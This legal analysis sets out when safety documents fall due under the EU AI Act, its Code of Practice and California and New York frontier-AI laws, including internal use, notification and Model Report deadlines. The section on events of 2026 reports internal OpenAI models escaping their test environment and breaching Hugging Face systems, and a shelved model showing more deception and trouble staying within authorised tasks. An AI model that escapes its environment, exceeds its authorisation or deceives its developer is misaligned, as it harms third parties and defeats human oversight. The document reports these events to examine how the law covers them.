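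If Carbon exceeds California's compute threshold, the due date for Google's transparency report again depends on what the first users were doing. Pichai promised in his post to give access to "trusted cyber defenders" that week, to more partners later and then to everyone else, which reads like the first stage of a launch. Google was still testing safeguards, which would matter if the defenders were helping with those tests, but the post does not describe them as testers. If this was a launch, the report was due when the first defender got access in the last week of October, and a report published with the wider release on 10 November would have been almost two weeks late.

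The EU date is less certain. If one of the first defenders was a company in the Union that used Carbon to secure its own systems, Google placed the model on the EU market when that company got access. If all of them were elsewhere and none brought the model into the Union, the date was 10 November or whenever customers in the Union first got access. Google's announcement of Carbon's prices on 28 October probably does not set the date, because customers could not yet take up the offer, although the EU's older product rules can treat an offer as supply.

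## Models used only inside the company

Developers usually use a new model internally before releasing it, and some models are never released. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025, updated May 2026), a legal commentary, reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. It also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that in early 2026 the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

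No customer or partner gets access to these models, so the due date for safety documents cannot depend on when they do. The EU treats some internal use as placing the model on the market. The American states exclude internal use from their definition of deployment and cover it with a separate duty that companies meet confidentially.

### Recital 97 step by step

No article of the AI Act states when a developer's own use of a general-purpose model makes its documents due. The main guidance is in the EU AI Act's *Recital 97*. Five of its sentences matter here, in this order:

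1. The duties on a model's provider apply once the model is on the market.
2. If a provider builds its own model into its own AI system, and then supplies that system or puts it into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
3. The duties do not apply when a provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes", as long as these are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights.
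4. Models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".
5. The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a developer uses only for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market.

The second step can cover internal use because a company can put a system into service "for own use in the Union". If a developer builds an unreleased model into a coding assistant and gives the assistant to its engineers in Dublin, the assistant is in service in the Union. The model inside it therefore counts as placed on the market, even though no one outside the company has used it.

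The third step exempts many of these cases, but only if both its conditions hold. The first depends on whether the model is "essential", a term the Act does not define. A model that screens every message to a public chatbot for dangerous requests is probably essential if the company would not run the chatbot without it, while a model that summarises staff meetings is not. The second condition fails if, for example, the company uses its model to rank job applicants or assess employees, because this affects their rights.

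### Two versions of the exemption

The European Commission has described the exemption in two ways. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers that predates its guidelines, lists a third condition, that the model must not pose systemic risk. On that reading, the exemption is of little use to the largest developers, whose models exceed the compute threshold for systemic risk.

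The guidelines of July 2025 do not repeat this condition. In the last example in paragraph 53, the European Commission treats a model as placed on the market if its developer uses it for internal processes that are essential for a product or service to third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. The example applies to all general-purpose models. The law firm Weil takes a similar position in *Are you a GPAI model provider*, saying that the Act "generally" does not apply to a model its developer uses only internally, provided that the use is not essential for a product or service to third parties and does not affect people's rights.

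Paragraph 53 only gives examples, and the Commission requires a case-by-case assessment, so the stricter answer of 2024 could still be its position. The order of the recital supports that answer, because the sentence about systemic risk directly follows the exemption for internal processes and reads most naturally as a limit on it. A developer could reply that "relevant obligations" means only those that already apply, and that under the first step none apply before a model reaches the market. "Always" would then mainly confirm that publishing a model under an open-source licence does not remove the duties.

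The guidelines also go further than the recital, which exempts a developer if both conditions hold. They treat its model as on the market if either condition fails. This does not follow from the recital's exemption, because a model can fall outside the exemption and still not meet the definition of being on the market. The second step of the recital treats such a model as on the market only if it is part of an AI system.

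In practice, that covers almost every model a company uses. According to Pistillo, a developer has to give a model tools, permissions and computing resources before it can do much useful work, and this turns the model into a system. The recital gives a user interface as an example of an added component that makes a model a system.

### Three internal uses

A hypothetical case can test the two versions of the exemption. A developer has an unreleased model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and its staff, including some in an EU office, use the model through an internal tool.

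**Writing the company's product code.** The staff use the model to write and repair the software behind a chatbot that Europeans pay for. The finished code runs without the model, so the model is arguably no more essential to the chatbot than any other programming tool. This changes if the company comes to depend on the model to keep the chatbot running, for instance because the model fixes faults at night and no employee understands the code well enough to do it. The date the safety documents fall due would then depend on a gradual change in how the company works, which nobody outside could observe and the company itself might not notice.

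**Training the next model.** The unreleased model writes practice problems for its successor and grades the answers. The successor will be a product for third parties, and without the older model it would turn out differently or not exist. That is a good argument that the older model is essential to providing that product. Lawmakers were also aware of the risk, since recital 110 mentions models that train other models. The EU's Code of Practice lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk.

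The developer's best defence is the exclusion in the fifth step of recital 97, because the developer uses the model only for research and development and the model has not reached the market. This defence depends on whether the exclusion covers research done with a model or only research done on it. Pistillo reads the related exclusion in Article 2(8) as covering the work that precedes a model's first use, but not the work the model later does. Recital 25 supports this reading, because it ends the exclusion for product-oriented research once a system goes into service. Recital 97 is less helpful, since it refers to models "used" for development without specifying whose development.

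Under the Commission's broad notion of a model, a large model and a smaller one distilled from it might count as one model. If so, a developer that sold only the smaller one would also place the larger one on the market. The developer would have a strong argument that the two are separate if it had given the smaller model its own pre-training run.

**Pure research.** Article 2(6) exempts models that a developer builds and uses only for scientific research. Pistillo suggests borrowing two tests from the EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, which also separates scientific from product-oriented research. The first is scale. REACH defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. The second is purpose, since product-oriented research aims to develop or improve something for production. Both tests would exempt a small model that researchers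 train to deceive so they can study whether safety training removes the deception. Work on using computer chips more efficiently would not be exempt.

The scale test fits AI poorly. Pistillo points out that the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and still purely scientific, and that the EU's data protection regulation does not mention scale when it describes scientific research. The purpose test can fail too, because a study of how models represent facts may improve the next product.

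A company that uses its unreleased general model to look for new drugs cannot rely on Article 2(6), because it did not build the model specifically for that research. Recital 109 seems broader, since it covers people who "develop or use" models for scientific research, but Pistillo argues that a recital cannot widen the article. The drug research might still qualify for the internal-use exemption.

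| Internal use, with some staff in the EU | If only the two conditions count | If models with systemic risk are always covered |
|---|---|---|
| Writing product code | Probably exempt, unless the product depends on the model | Covered |
| Training the next model | Unclear, with a good case that the model is essential | Covered, unless the research exclusion applies |
| Research with a general model | Probably exempt, unless the research is essential to a product | Covered, unless the research exclusion applies |
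| Research with a model built only for research | Outside the Act | Outside the Act |

If everyone who uses the tool works in California, the developer has not put it into service in the Union, so the second step does not apply. The Commission's example does not specify where the internal processes must take place, so it could be read to cover a model that never leaves San Francisco but is essential to a chatbot sold in Europe. That reading would be hard to reconcile with Article 3(9), under which the model itself must become available on the Union market. A developer that wants certainty can keep its European staff off the tool, which delays the EU date with little disruption if most of its researchers are in America.

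### Whether a recital can do this

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Lawfare, September), argues that models never released to the public may still fall under the Act. The main objection is that placing on the market requires supply on the Union market, and a company that uses its own model has not supplied it to anyone.

Article 3(11) refers to supply "for own use", so in the Act's vocabulary a company can supply something to itself. The word "supply" is therefore less of an obstacle to covering models used in-house than it appears. The requirement of a commercial activity is not a serious obstacle either. The Blue Guide describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and the EU's deforestation regulation counts use in a trader's own business as commercial activity. Pistillo also argues from the Act's purpose that if it left out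 general-purpose models used in-house, it would cover a company's weaker internal systems and miss the ones most likely to cause serious harm.

The word "market" is the greater difficulty. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. Putting into service covers a company's own use, and lawmakers applied that term only to systems. If own use also counted as placing on the market, the two terms would mean nearly the same thing, as Pistillo acknowledges. The definitions also differ, since putting into service refers to use "in the Union", while placing on the market depends on supply for distribution or use "on the Union market".

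A recital cannot fix this by itself. Pistillo supports the use of recital 97 by citing *Casa Fleischhandels*, a 1989 case in which the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a recital may "cast light on the interpretation" of a legal rule. But Pistillo also cites later judgments, from 1998 to 2026, to show that recital 109 cannot depart from the Act's articles. A developer could use those judgments against recital 97, arguing that it adds an event the article leaves out rather than explaining what "placing on the market" means.

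The wording favours the developer, especially if it uses a model without selling anything that depends on it. The Commission's case is stronger where the model helps to run a product that Europeans buy, because the model can then be linked to a sale on the Union market. The Court also gives weight to a law's purpose, which helps the Commission. Article 55 covers systemic risk "from the development" of models, so the lawmaker is unlikely to have thought that risk begins with the first customer. Pistillo regards the question as open.

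If the Commission is right, the main result would be a technical file that the AI Office could request. No outside firms would be building on the model, so nobody would read the documentation meant for them. But the developer would also have to publish its summary of the training content, which would reveal a model it might have wanted to keep secret. The Commission should already know about the largest models, since developers must notify it when they expect to cross the compute threshold.

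### What the American states require

In all three states, a developer's own use of a frontier model does not trigger the public transparency report, because no third party gets access.

SB 53 deals with internal use separately, in three provisions that apply only to large frontier developers. Under section 22757.12(a)(4), as reproduced in AGORA, the developer's published safety framework must describe how the developer reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Under (a)(10), the framework must also describe how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Under (d), the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months,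 or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to the office in writing.

These summaries are confidential, so the public can read how a company plans to handle internal use but not what it found. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The office's annual report, required from 2027, covers safety incidents, not the summaries.

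This approach avoids the EU's difficulty with the word "market", but it has weaknesses. The act does not define "extensively", so a company decides when a trial among its engineers has become extensive use. The duty to send summaries covers "any assessment", but the act does not fix how often a developer must make one. That depends on the framework the developer writes and must then follow. Summaries are also due on a calendar schedule rather than when a model is first used, so a developer that reports at the end of each quarter could start using a new model on 5 January and first mention it to the state on 31 March. Smaller frontier developers do not have to write a framework or send summaries.

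New York added a similar duty in its 2026 amendments, so from 2027 a large developer in both states will have to send summaries about internal use to each.

Two earlier bills covered a developer's own use of its models. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, required a developer to assess whether a covered model could cause critical harm before using it for anything beyond training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. The exception covered only training or evaluating the model itself, so a developer would have needed an assessment before using it to train a successor. The bill did this without widening the meaning of "deploy". The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, instead defined "deploy" to include using a frontier model as well as making it available to others, with exceptions for developing and evaluating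 models. A developer would have had to have a written safety protocol and publish a redacted copy before such use began.

The 2026 amendments replaced that definition with California's. In both states, the stricter rule would have required test results or a safety protocol before a company could use a model for ordinary internal work. Its replacement gives developers more freedom to use a new model early, but the state learns about the risks some weeks later.

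### Three events of 2026

In July, OpenAI models that the company was testing internally escaped their test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, which Andrš quotes, an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident.

SB 53 did not require a transparency report for that model as long as only OpenAI used it. It did require OpenAI to have a framework covering the risks of internal use and to send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks. Outsiders cannot check whether a summary mentioned the research model, and the act leaves it unclear whether testing a model counts as using it. The act also requires developers to report safety incidents, but a break-in that injures nobody and does far less than $1 billion of damage could qualify only if the model deceived its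 own developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

Sources disagree on whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report the German wiki incident. Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents involving models with systemic risk, but this duty begins once a model is on the market, as TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out. OpenAI had never released the research model involved. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the incident was reportable, but warn that future ones may not be. They add that OpenAI did inform the AI Office.

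One possible explanation is that more than one model took part. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes an agent that ran on two OpenAI models. If one of them was already on the EU market, Article 55 applied to that model. In any case, the Commission could not yet have fined OpenAI in July.

Regulators receive an incident report after something has gone wrong. They might have learned of the risk beforehand from a technical file on the research model, but OpenAI had a good argument that none was due, because testing a model before it reaches the market is the clearest example of what Article 2(8) excludes.

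In a second case, OpenAI filed an EU incident report about its agents, which had spent two months exchanging messages on a dormant German wiki. The Commission would not say when it received the report. According to TNW, neither OpenAI nor the Commission has publicly explained whether the argument about unreleased models also applies to those agents.

The next event involved a model that OpenAI had planned to sell. Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The reported problems included more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

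No American state required OpenAI to publish those results unless it had already given the model to an outsider for ordinary use. A developer that cancels a launch does not have to publish a transparency report, so the public gets a summary of a model's risks if the model passes its tests and goes on sale, but not if it fails them. This makes sense if the model is no longer in use, because it can do little harm, but less sense if the developer's staff continue to work with it. OpenAI's framework would then have to cover the decision to use the model extensively, and California would receive a summary of any assessment of the risks, but the public would still learn nothing.

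In the EU, the test results could become due later. If OpenAI sells another version from the same pre-training run in Europe, the European Commission will regard it as the same model. The technical file must cover the model's testing and evaluation results, so the AI Office could reasonably expect it to include the failed tests. If OpenAI never sells such a version, the office's right to see those tests depends on whether internal use by OpenAI's European staff counts as placing the model on the market.

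On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced that, as an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model internally for research on making models more powerful (Amodei, November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

None of the laws required this wait or a document at the end of it. Capabilities research with a new model is the second of the three uses above, training the next model. Under the AI Act, the technical file might therefore be due when that research starts in an EU office. In California, the framework must describe the review that precedes extensive internal use, but the developer can hold that review on the day the model is ready and send the state the summary up to three months later.

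Anthropic could make the wait binding by adding it to the framework it must follow under SB 53. It could still shorten the wait later, but if the change was material, it would have to publish the new text and its reasons for the change within 30 days. If the wait remains only an announcement, Anthropic can end it without telling anyone.

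## How long before or after the event each document is due

Some documents are due months before the event that triggers them, some on the day itself and some up to three weeks later. In California, the developer publishes the main document on its website. In the EU, nearly everything goes to the AI Office in confidence, and developers must file it through a secure platform called EU SEND, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

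| Document | Who receives it | Event | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification (AI Act) | European Commission | The developer learns that a model will pass 10^25 operations | Within two weeks |
| Safety framework (Code of Practice) | AI Office | Notification, and placing on the market | Four weeks after notification or two weeks before placing on the market, whichever is earlier |
| Model Report (Code of Practice) | AI Office | Placing on the market | By the same day, or up to 15 business days later |
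| Technical file (AI Act) | AI Office, on request | Placing on the market | Ready by the same day |
| Documentation for firms that build on the model (AI Act) | Those firms | Placing on the market | By the same day |
| Summary of training content (AI Act) | The public | Placing on the market | By the same day |
| Summaries of the framework and Model Report (Code of Practice) | The public, if necessary | None | No date |
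| Transparency report (California) | The public | Deployment | By the same day |
| Safety framework (California) | The public | Becoming a large frontier developer | At once |
| Summary of internal-use risks (California) | Office of Emergency Services | None | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |

### The notification

The notification is due first and contains the least information. *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for systemic risk "or it becomes known that it will be met". The Commission interprets this broadly in its guidelines. Under the guidelines, a notification may be due as soon as the developer can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to pass the compute threshold, and the developer should estimate the compute before pre-training starts.

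The developer must report the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 operations, and explain how it made the estimate. It does not have to report test results, which do not exist before training.

The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% in the estimate of training compute. A developer that expects to use 8 × 10^24 operations, and so does not notify, may end up using slightly more than the threshold of 10^25. It must therefore keep monitoring its compute throughout training and afterwards, and notify within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold. The count includes compute used to generate unpublished synthetic training data, even examples the developer discards, so a developer that leaves it out may cross the threshold sooner than it expects.

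A developer can argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to answer.

The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. Article 52 sets no deadline for adding a model and requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, so the list may not reveal a training run that the developer wants to keep secret.

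### A provider with nothing on the market

Article 52 puts the duty to notify on "the relevant provider", but a company becomes a model's provider only by placing it on the market. Read literally, Article 52 would therefore not bind a company that is still training its model.

Recital 97 ties providers' duties to market placement, and Article 2(8) excludes earlier development work from the Act. Both support the literal reading. Pistillo finds it unclear whether the exclusion covers all of development, from early experiments through pre-training to fine-tuning, or only some stages. If it covers pre-training, the notification falls due when the Act does not yet apply.

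But if the duty began only at market placement, as the literal reading holds, the words "it becomes known that it will be met" would have almost no effect, because companies plan their largest training runs long before they sell anything. Recital 112, which the guidelines quote, also refers to providers that can know before training ends whether their model will pass the threshold. Lawmakers evidently used "provider" there to mean a company still training its model.

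One solution is to treat a company that already sells an older model as a provider. This would cover OpenAI and Google but not a newcomer. The word "relevant" also suggests that Article 52 refers to the provider of the model in question.

The Commission looks instead at what the company intends. When the rules took effect in August 2025, it expected notifications from companies that were training, or planning to train, a model with systemic risk "with a view to placing the model on the market". Its questions and answers on the Code of Practice also refer to models "to be placed on the EU market". This is probably the best reading, because it gives the early deadline a purpose without extending the duty to every laboratory experiment.

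The notification deadline depends on a company's plans. A developer that trains a very large model purely for its own use in California could conclude that it has nothing to notify. If it decides a year later to sell the model in Europe, the two weeks, which run from when the model passed the threshold, will have expired long ago. It would be sensible to count them from the decision to sell instead, but neither the Act nor the guidelines provide for this.

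The uncertainty matters because the Commission can fine a provider that misses a notification and designate its model as posing systemic risk. Fines for breaking the rules on general-purpose models can reach 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The framework

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) sets the dates for the framework and the Model Report. These dates bind only companies that have signed the chapter. The Commission expects other developers of models with systemic risk to report how they comply, but its guidelines set no date for that.

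Under Measure 1.1, a signatory must confirm its framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. "Confirm" means the framework has received the approvals the signatory's own procedures require. The signatory must then give the AI Office access to the unredacted text within five business days of confirming it.

Both limits apply, so the framework is due by the earlier one. If a developer notifies the Commission more than six weeks before launch, the four-week limit comes first, and the choice of release event doesn't affect the due date. The two-week limit matters mostly for a model that crosses the threshold shortly before launch, for instance in a final round of reinforcement learning.

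A framework covers a company's models in general, so a signatory that already has one only needs to keep it up to date. These dates therefore matter most to a company developing its first model with systemic risk.

### The Model Report and the permitted delay

Signatories must create the Model Report before placing the model on the market, and Measure 7.7 requires them to give the AI Office access to it by the time of that placement. The report must describe how the model has been used, including to develop other models. The AI Office may therefore learn of months of internal use only when the model is placed on the market.

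Measure 7.7 lets a signatory deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and the signatory provides an interim report "without delay". The interim report must justify the decision to accept the model's risks, state what would undermine that justification, explain how the signatory reached the decision, and describe any material changes in the wider risk landscape.

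The interim report can leave out the evaluation results, sample outputs and outside evaluators' reports that belong in the full version. For up to three weeks, the AI Office may therefore have the company's conclusion without most of the evidence for it, while customers are already using the model. Signatories must still complete a full risk assessment before placing the model on the market.

The good-faith condition has probably become harder to meet. In its questions and answers, the European Commission promised that the AI Office would treat signatories that had not fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith, but that promise expired on 2 August 2026. The Code does not specify whether a signatory must ask for the delay in advance or what would count against the signatory, so a developer that relies on the delay without first contacting the AI Office is taking a risk.

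### Updates to the Model Report

A heavily retrained version of a model already on the EU market does not count as a new placement under the Commission's guidelines. Measure 7.6 still requires signatories to update the Model Report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification for accepting the risks has been materially undermined, for example by a material change in the model's abilities through further training. A signatory that makes such a change deliberately and intends to release the changed model must finish a full risk assessment and the update before that model becomes available.

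The AI Office may receive the update after customers receive the model, because Measure 7.7 allows five business days from the day the company confirms an update. The optional delay of 15 business days also covers updates, so the AI Office could wait 20 business days if a signatory can add the two periods together. The Code requires the signatory to have "completed" the update before release but counts the five days from when it is "confirmed". A company that finished the text but postponed the final approval might claim that the five days had not begun, although this would do little to show good faith.

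If a risk comes to light without a deliberate change, for instance through a serious incident, the signatory has a "reasonable" time to complete its update. For its most capable models on the market, it must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this report if the model has not changed, if the signatory will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model is as safe as one the signatory has already assessed.

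### What other firms and the public receive

The European Commission says that firms building on a model should not have to ask for its documentation. The Code's transparency chapter is looser in practice. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, an online summary, signatories publish contact details for requests and give downstream firms the necessary documentation within 14 days, unless they have a legitimate reason for delay. The 14 days presumably run from the request, so a firm that asks on the day it gets the model could spend two weeks building on it with incomplete information. This arrangement is likely to become the working standard because the Commission concentrates on whether signatories follow the Code.

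The EU sets no deadline for publishing safety information. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The measure does not state who decides whether publication is necessary, so the signatory makes the initial decision. A developer could comply by publishing a summary long after launch, or by publishing nothing if it judged that publication would not reduce any risk.

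### California's dates

California's transparency report has no grace period, and SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, has no equivalent of the EU's interim report. A developer cannot publish half the required summaries on the day of deployment and the rest three weeks later.

A company must have a framework from the moment it becomes a large frontier developer, whether or not it has launched a model. It becomes one when it starts training a frontier model after a year with revenue above $500 million, or on 1 January following such a year if it has already trained a frontier model. The act allows no time after that to write the framework, whereas the EU's Code allows up to four weeks after notification, or less if a launch is imminent.

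Large developers have 30 days to publish a material change to their framework, and they can launch a model within that period. A developer could relax a rule on 1 September, deploy a model under the relaxed rule that day, and publish the change on 1 October. Its transparency report would have to summarise assessments made under a version of the framework that nobody outside the company had seen. Under the EU's Code, the AI Office would have the changed text within five business days of its confirmation, but the public might never see it.

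Confidential summaries of risks from internal use are due every three months by default, but a developer may choose another reasonable schedule. The act does not define "reasonable" or require the Office of Emergency Services to approve the choice. A yearly schedule would be hard to defend given the three-month default, while a schedule tied to each new model might serve the office better than the default. With a fixed calendar, unlike a release trigger, a developer cannot postpone the due date by calling a launch a preview.

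Deadlines for incident reports run from when the developer learns of the incident. In California a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Signatories of the EU's Code have two days after learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

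### One launch with three possible dates

Suppose a large developer that has signed the Code gives partner companies access to a new model on 1 September 2026, opens a public preview on 15 September and declares general availability on 20 October. The model's training took more than 10^26 operations, so both the EU's rules for systemic risk and California's law cover it. Some of the partners are EU companies that use the model in their own work. The table shows the deadlines that would follow from treating each event as the trigger, ignoring public holidays.

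| Stage treated as the event | EU framework, under the two-week limit | Model Report | Model Report with the full delay | California transparency report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner access, 1 September | 18 August | 1 September | 22 September | 1 September |
| Public preview, 15 September | 1 September | 15 September | 6 October | 15 September |
| General availability, 20 October | 6 October | 20 October | 10 November | 20 October |

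Using general availability instead of partner access as the trigger delays the Model Report by 49 days, compared with 21 days for the permitted delay. A developer that used both would deliver the full report on 10 November, ten weeks after its partners began using the model.

General availability is the hardest of the three dates to defend, because the public would have been using the same model since 15 September. The more realistic dispute is between partner access and the preview. These are only 14 days apart, less than the permitted delay, but a developer that chooses the wrong one can also lose the delay.

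If the developer believes the preview is the triggering event, it will send an interim report on 15 September and the full report on 6 October. If the AI Office then decides the model reached the market on 1 September, no interim report existed when it was due, so the developer did not meet a condition for delaying the full report. The full report is five weeks late, even though the developer followed its own timetable.

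The framework column applies only if the developer notified the Commission late. For a model of this size, the developer would have known how much compute training would use before pre-training began. If it notified the Commission on 19 January, the framework was due by 16 February, whichever launch date counts.

In California, the transparency report is due on 1 September because the partners use the model for their own work. If they were mainly evaluating it, the report would be due on 15 September. If the developer's staff started using the model in July and the company reports at the end of each quarter, the state receives its summary of internal risks on 30 September, about four weeks after the transparency report is published.

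The AI Office could also read that report on the developer's website on 1 September. If the developer used the full delay, the office would get its first summary of the test results from this Californian document, which is written for the public, three weeks before it received the Model Report.

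## Who decides that the event has happened, and how the wording could be tightened

Under all these laws, the developer first decides whether a document is due. It knows who is using its model and why, and no regulator has to confirm its decision before a launch. If it decides that no document is due, it publishes nothing, and outsiders may have no reason to question the decision.

### The developer's own judgements

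Lawyers encourage companies to settle these questions in advance. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, a checklist for companies' chief lawyers, advises them to identify every use that may count as "deployment" under SB 53 and to write their own definitions of undefined terms that trigger a deadline.

The developer's purpose determines whether outsiders have access mainly to evaluate a model, and the developer produces most of the evidence of that purpose. It writes the invitation, the contract and the feedback form, and can call the arrangement a trial in all three. It has similar freedom over internal use. In the EU, the developer decides whether a process that relies on its model is essential to a product, and in California it decides whether its staff use the model "extensively".

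The developer also decides when a model is "substantially modified" and so needs a new transparency report. SB 53 does not define the phrase, and section 22757.12(a)(6), in AGORA's copy, leaves each large developer to describe in its framework how it makes that decision. Because a large developer must comply with its own framework, the Attorney General can hold it to a clearly stated method. But the act sets no minimum standard, so a vague method commits the developer to very little. Smaller frontier developers must also publish new reports, but without a framework they need not state a method.

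A hypothetical update shows how much depends on the method. A developer documents a model in May. By November, the model has the same product name, but further reinforcement learning has added 4% to its training compute and raised its success rate on a test of finding security flaws from 20% to 40%.

| Method stated in the framework | New report in November? |
|---|---|
| Training compute has grown by at least 10% | No |
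| The score on any dangerous-capability test has risen by at least half | Yes |
| The model has reached a higher risk level | Only if 40% is enough for that level |
| The developer has given the model a new name | No |

The test-score method fits the purpose of the report best, because a doubled score makes the old risk summary misleading. But the developer has to retest each update to find out whether a report is due, and if it rarely tests, it will usually not know. A compute method takes less work to apply but can miss large improvements. It also has to specify which earlier version each update is compared with. Five successive updates of 4% add almost 22% to the original compute, yet none reaches 10% if each version is compared only with the one before it.

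An earlier draft of the bill, the July 2025 text described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), would have required a developer to explain when a modified model needed "additional assessments" as well as a new report. The enacted provision mentions the disclosures but not the assessments.

### Who can overrule the developer

In the EU, the Commission can decide that the event has happened. A company that disagrees can challenge a fine in the EU courts, where the Commission's guidelines are not binding and the Court of Justice has the final say. A regulation in force since 10 August 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, sets out the steps before a fine, including written observations from the company and access to the file. A final ruling on a launch date could therefore come years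 after the launch.

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 91* lets the Commission request documents from a model's "provider", so a company could argue that the Commission has no power to ask about a model that is not yet on the market. A court would probably be reluctant to accept this, since a company could then avoid questions about whether its model is on the market by saying that it isn't. The AI Office can also start with a "structured dialogue" before making a formal request, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*.

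According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, firms that build on a model can complain to the AI Office, and people who work with a provider can use a confidential whistleblower tool. A partner company knows when its access began, but it has little reason to report a supplier for giving it early access.

The AI Office also has few staff to carry out investigations. Soares puts its staff at 145 in July 2026, with 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues that the legal text is mostly adequate and that the EU needs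 an AI Office that does not rely on "developer self-attestation".

In the American states, attorneys general and then courts decide whether the event has happened. A customer or competitor in California who suspects that a report is late cannot sue. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticises the act for providing no systematic check on compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

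The employees most likely to know about early access may work in sales. SB 53's own whistleblower protections do not cover sales staff, but the act leaves in place the general protection in California's Labor Code for employees who report a violation of law, and sales staff can rely on that.

### Official action up to December 2026

No court or regulator appears to have ruled on whether a particular model had been deployed or placed on the market. The AI Office's first formal requests for information came closest to such a ruling. A legal briefing on Mondaq dates them to 29 August 2026, but Borak (2026) had already reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

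The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Some concerned the safety and security of models, including outside evaluation and monitoring after release. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said these went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and about 20 others received questions on copyright and training data. She confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. The Commission also sent guidance on carrying out external evaluations.

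None of the published descriptions mentions a question about when a model reached the market. But the copyright requests went to companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content, and a company owes that summary only once its model is on the market. The AI Office must therefore have assumed that these companies had models on the market. A company could reply that its model was on the market before August 2025, so it has until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office would then have to check the date, which it has not publicly done. A Commission spokesman described the requests as a step before any formal investigation, according to Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

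California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, and does not mention SB 53. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta asked the court to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from practices he considers risky. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified.

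These general claims do not require a model to have been deployed. When Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September, he described a responsibility to prevent cyberattacks "either during model testing and development or once models are placed into service" (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The Attorney General has less reason to ask a court what "deploy" means if he can seek more under older laws than under SB 53.

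Advice on implementing the act has so far focused on other questions. The summary of *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, gives three examples of choices California must make early: which companies to cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be, and how to sort information about incidents.

### Why unclear wording favours waiting

A developer gains time by reading a trigger narrowly. It can finish its tests while partners are already using the model, keep the model secret from competitors, and announce the results together with the product. Virkkunen has warned that fierce competition may lead companies to market products they have not tested enough, and a later deadline makes that easier.

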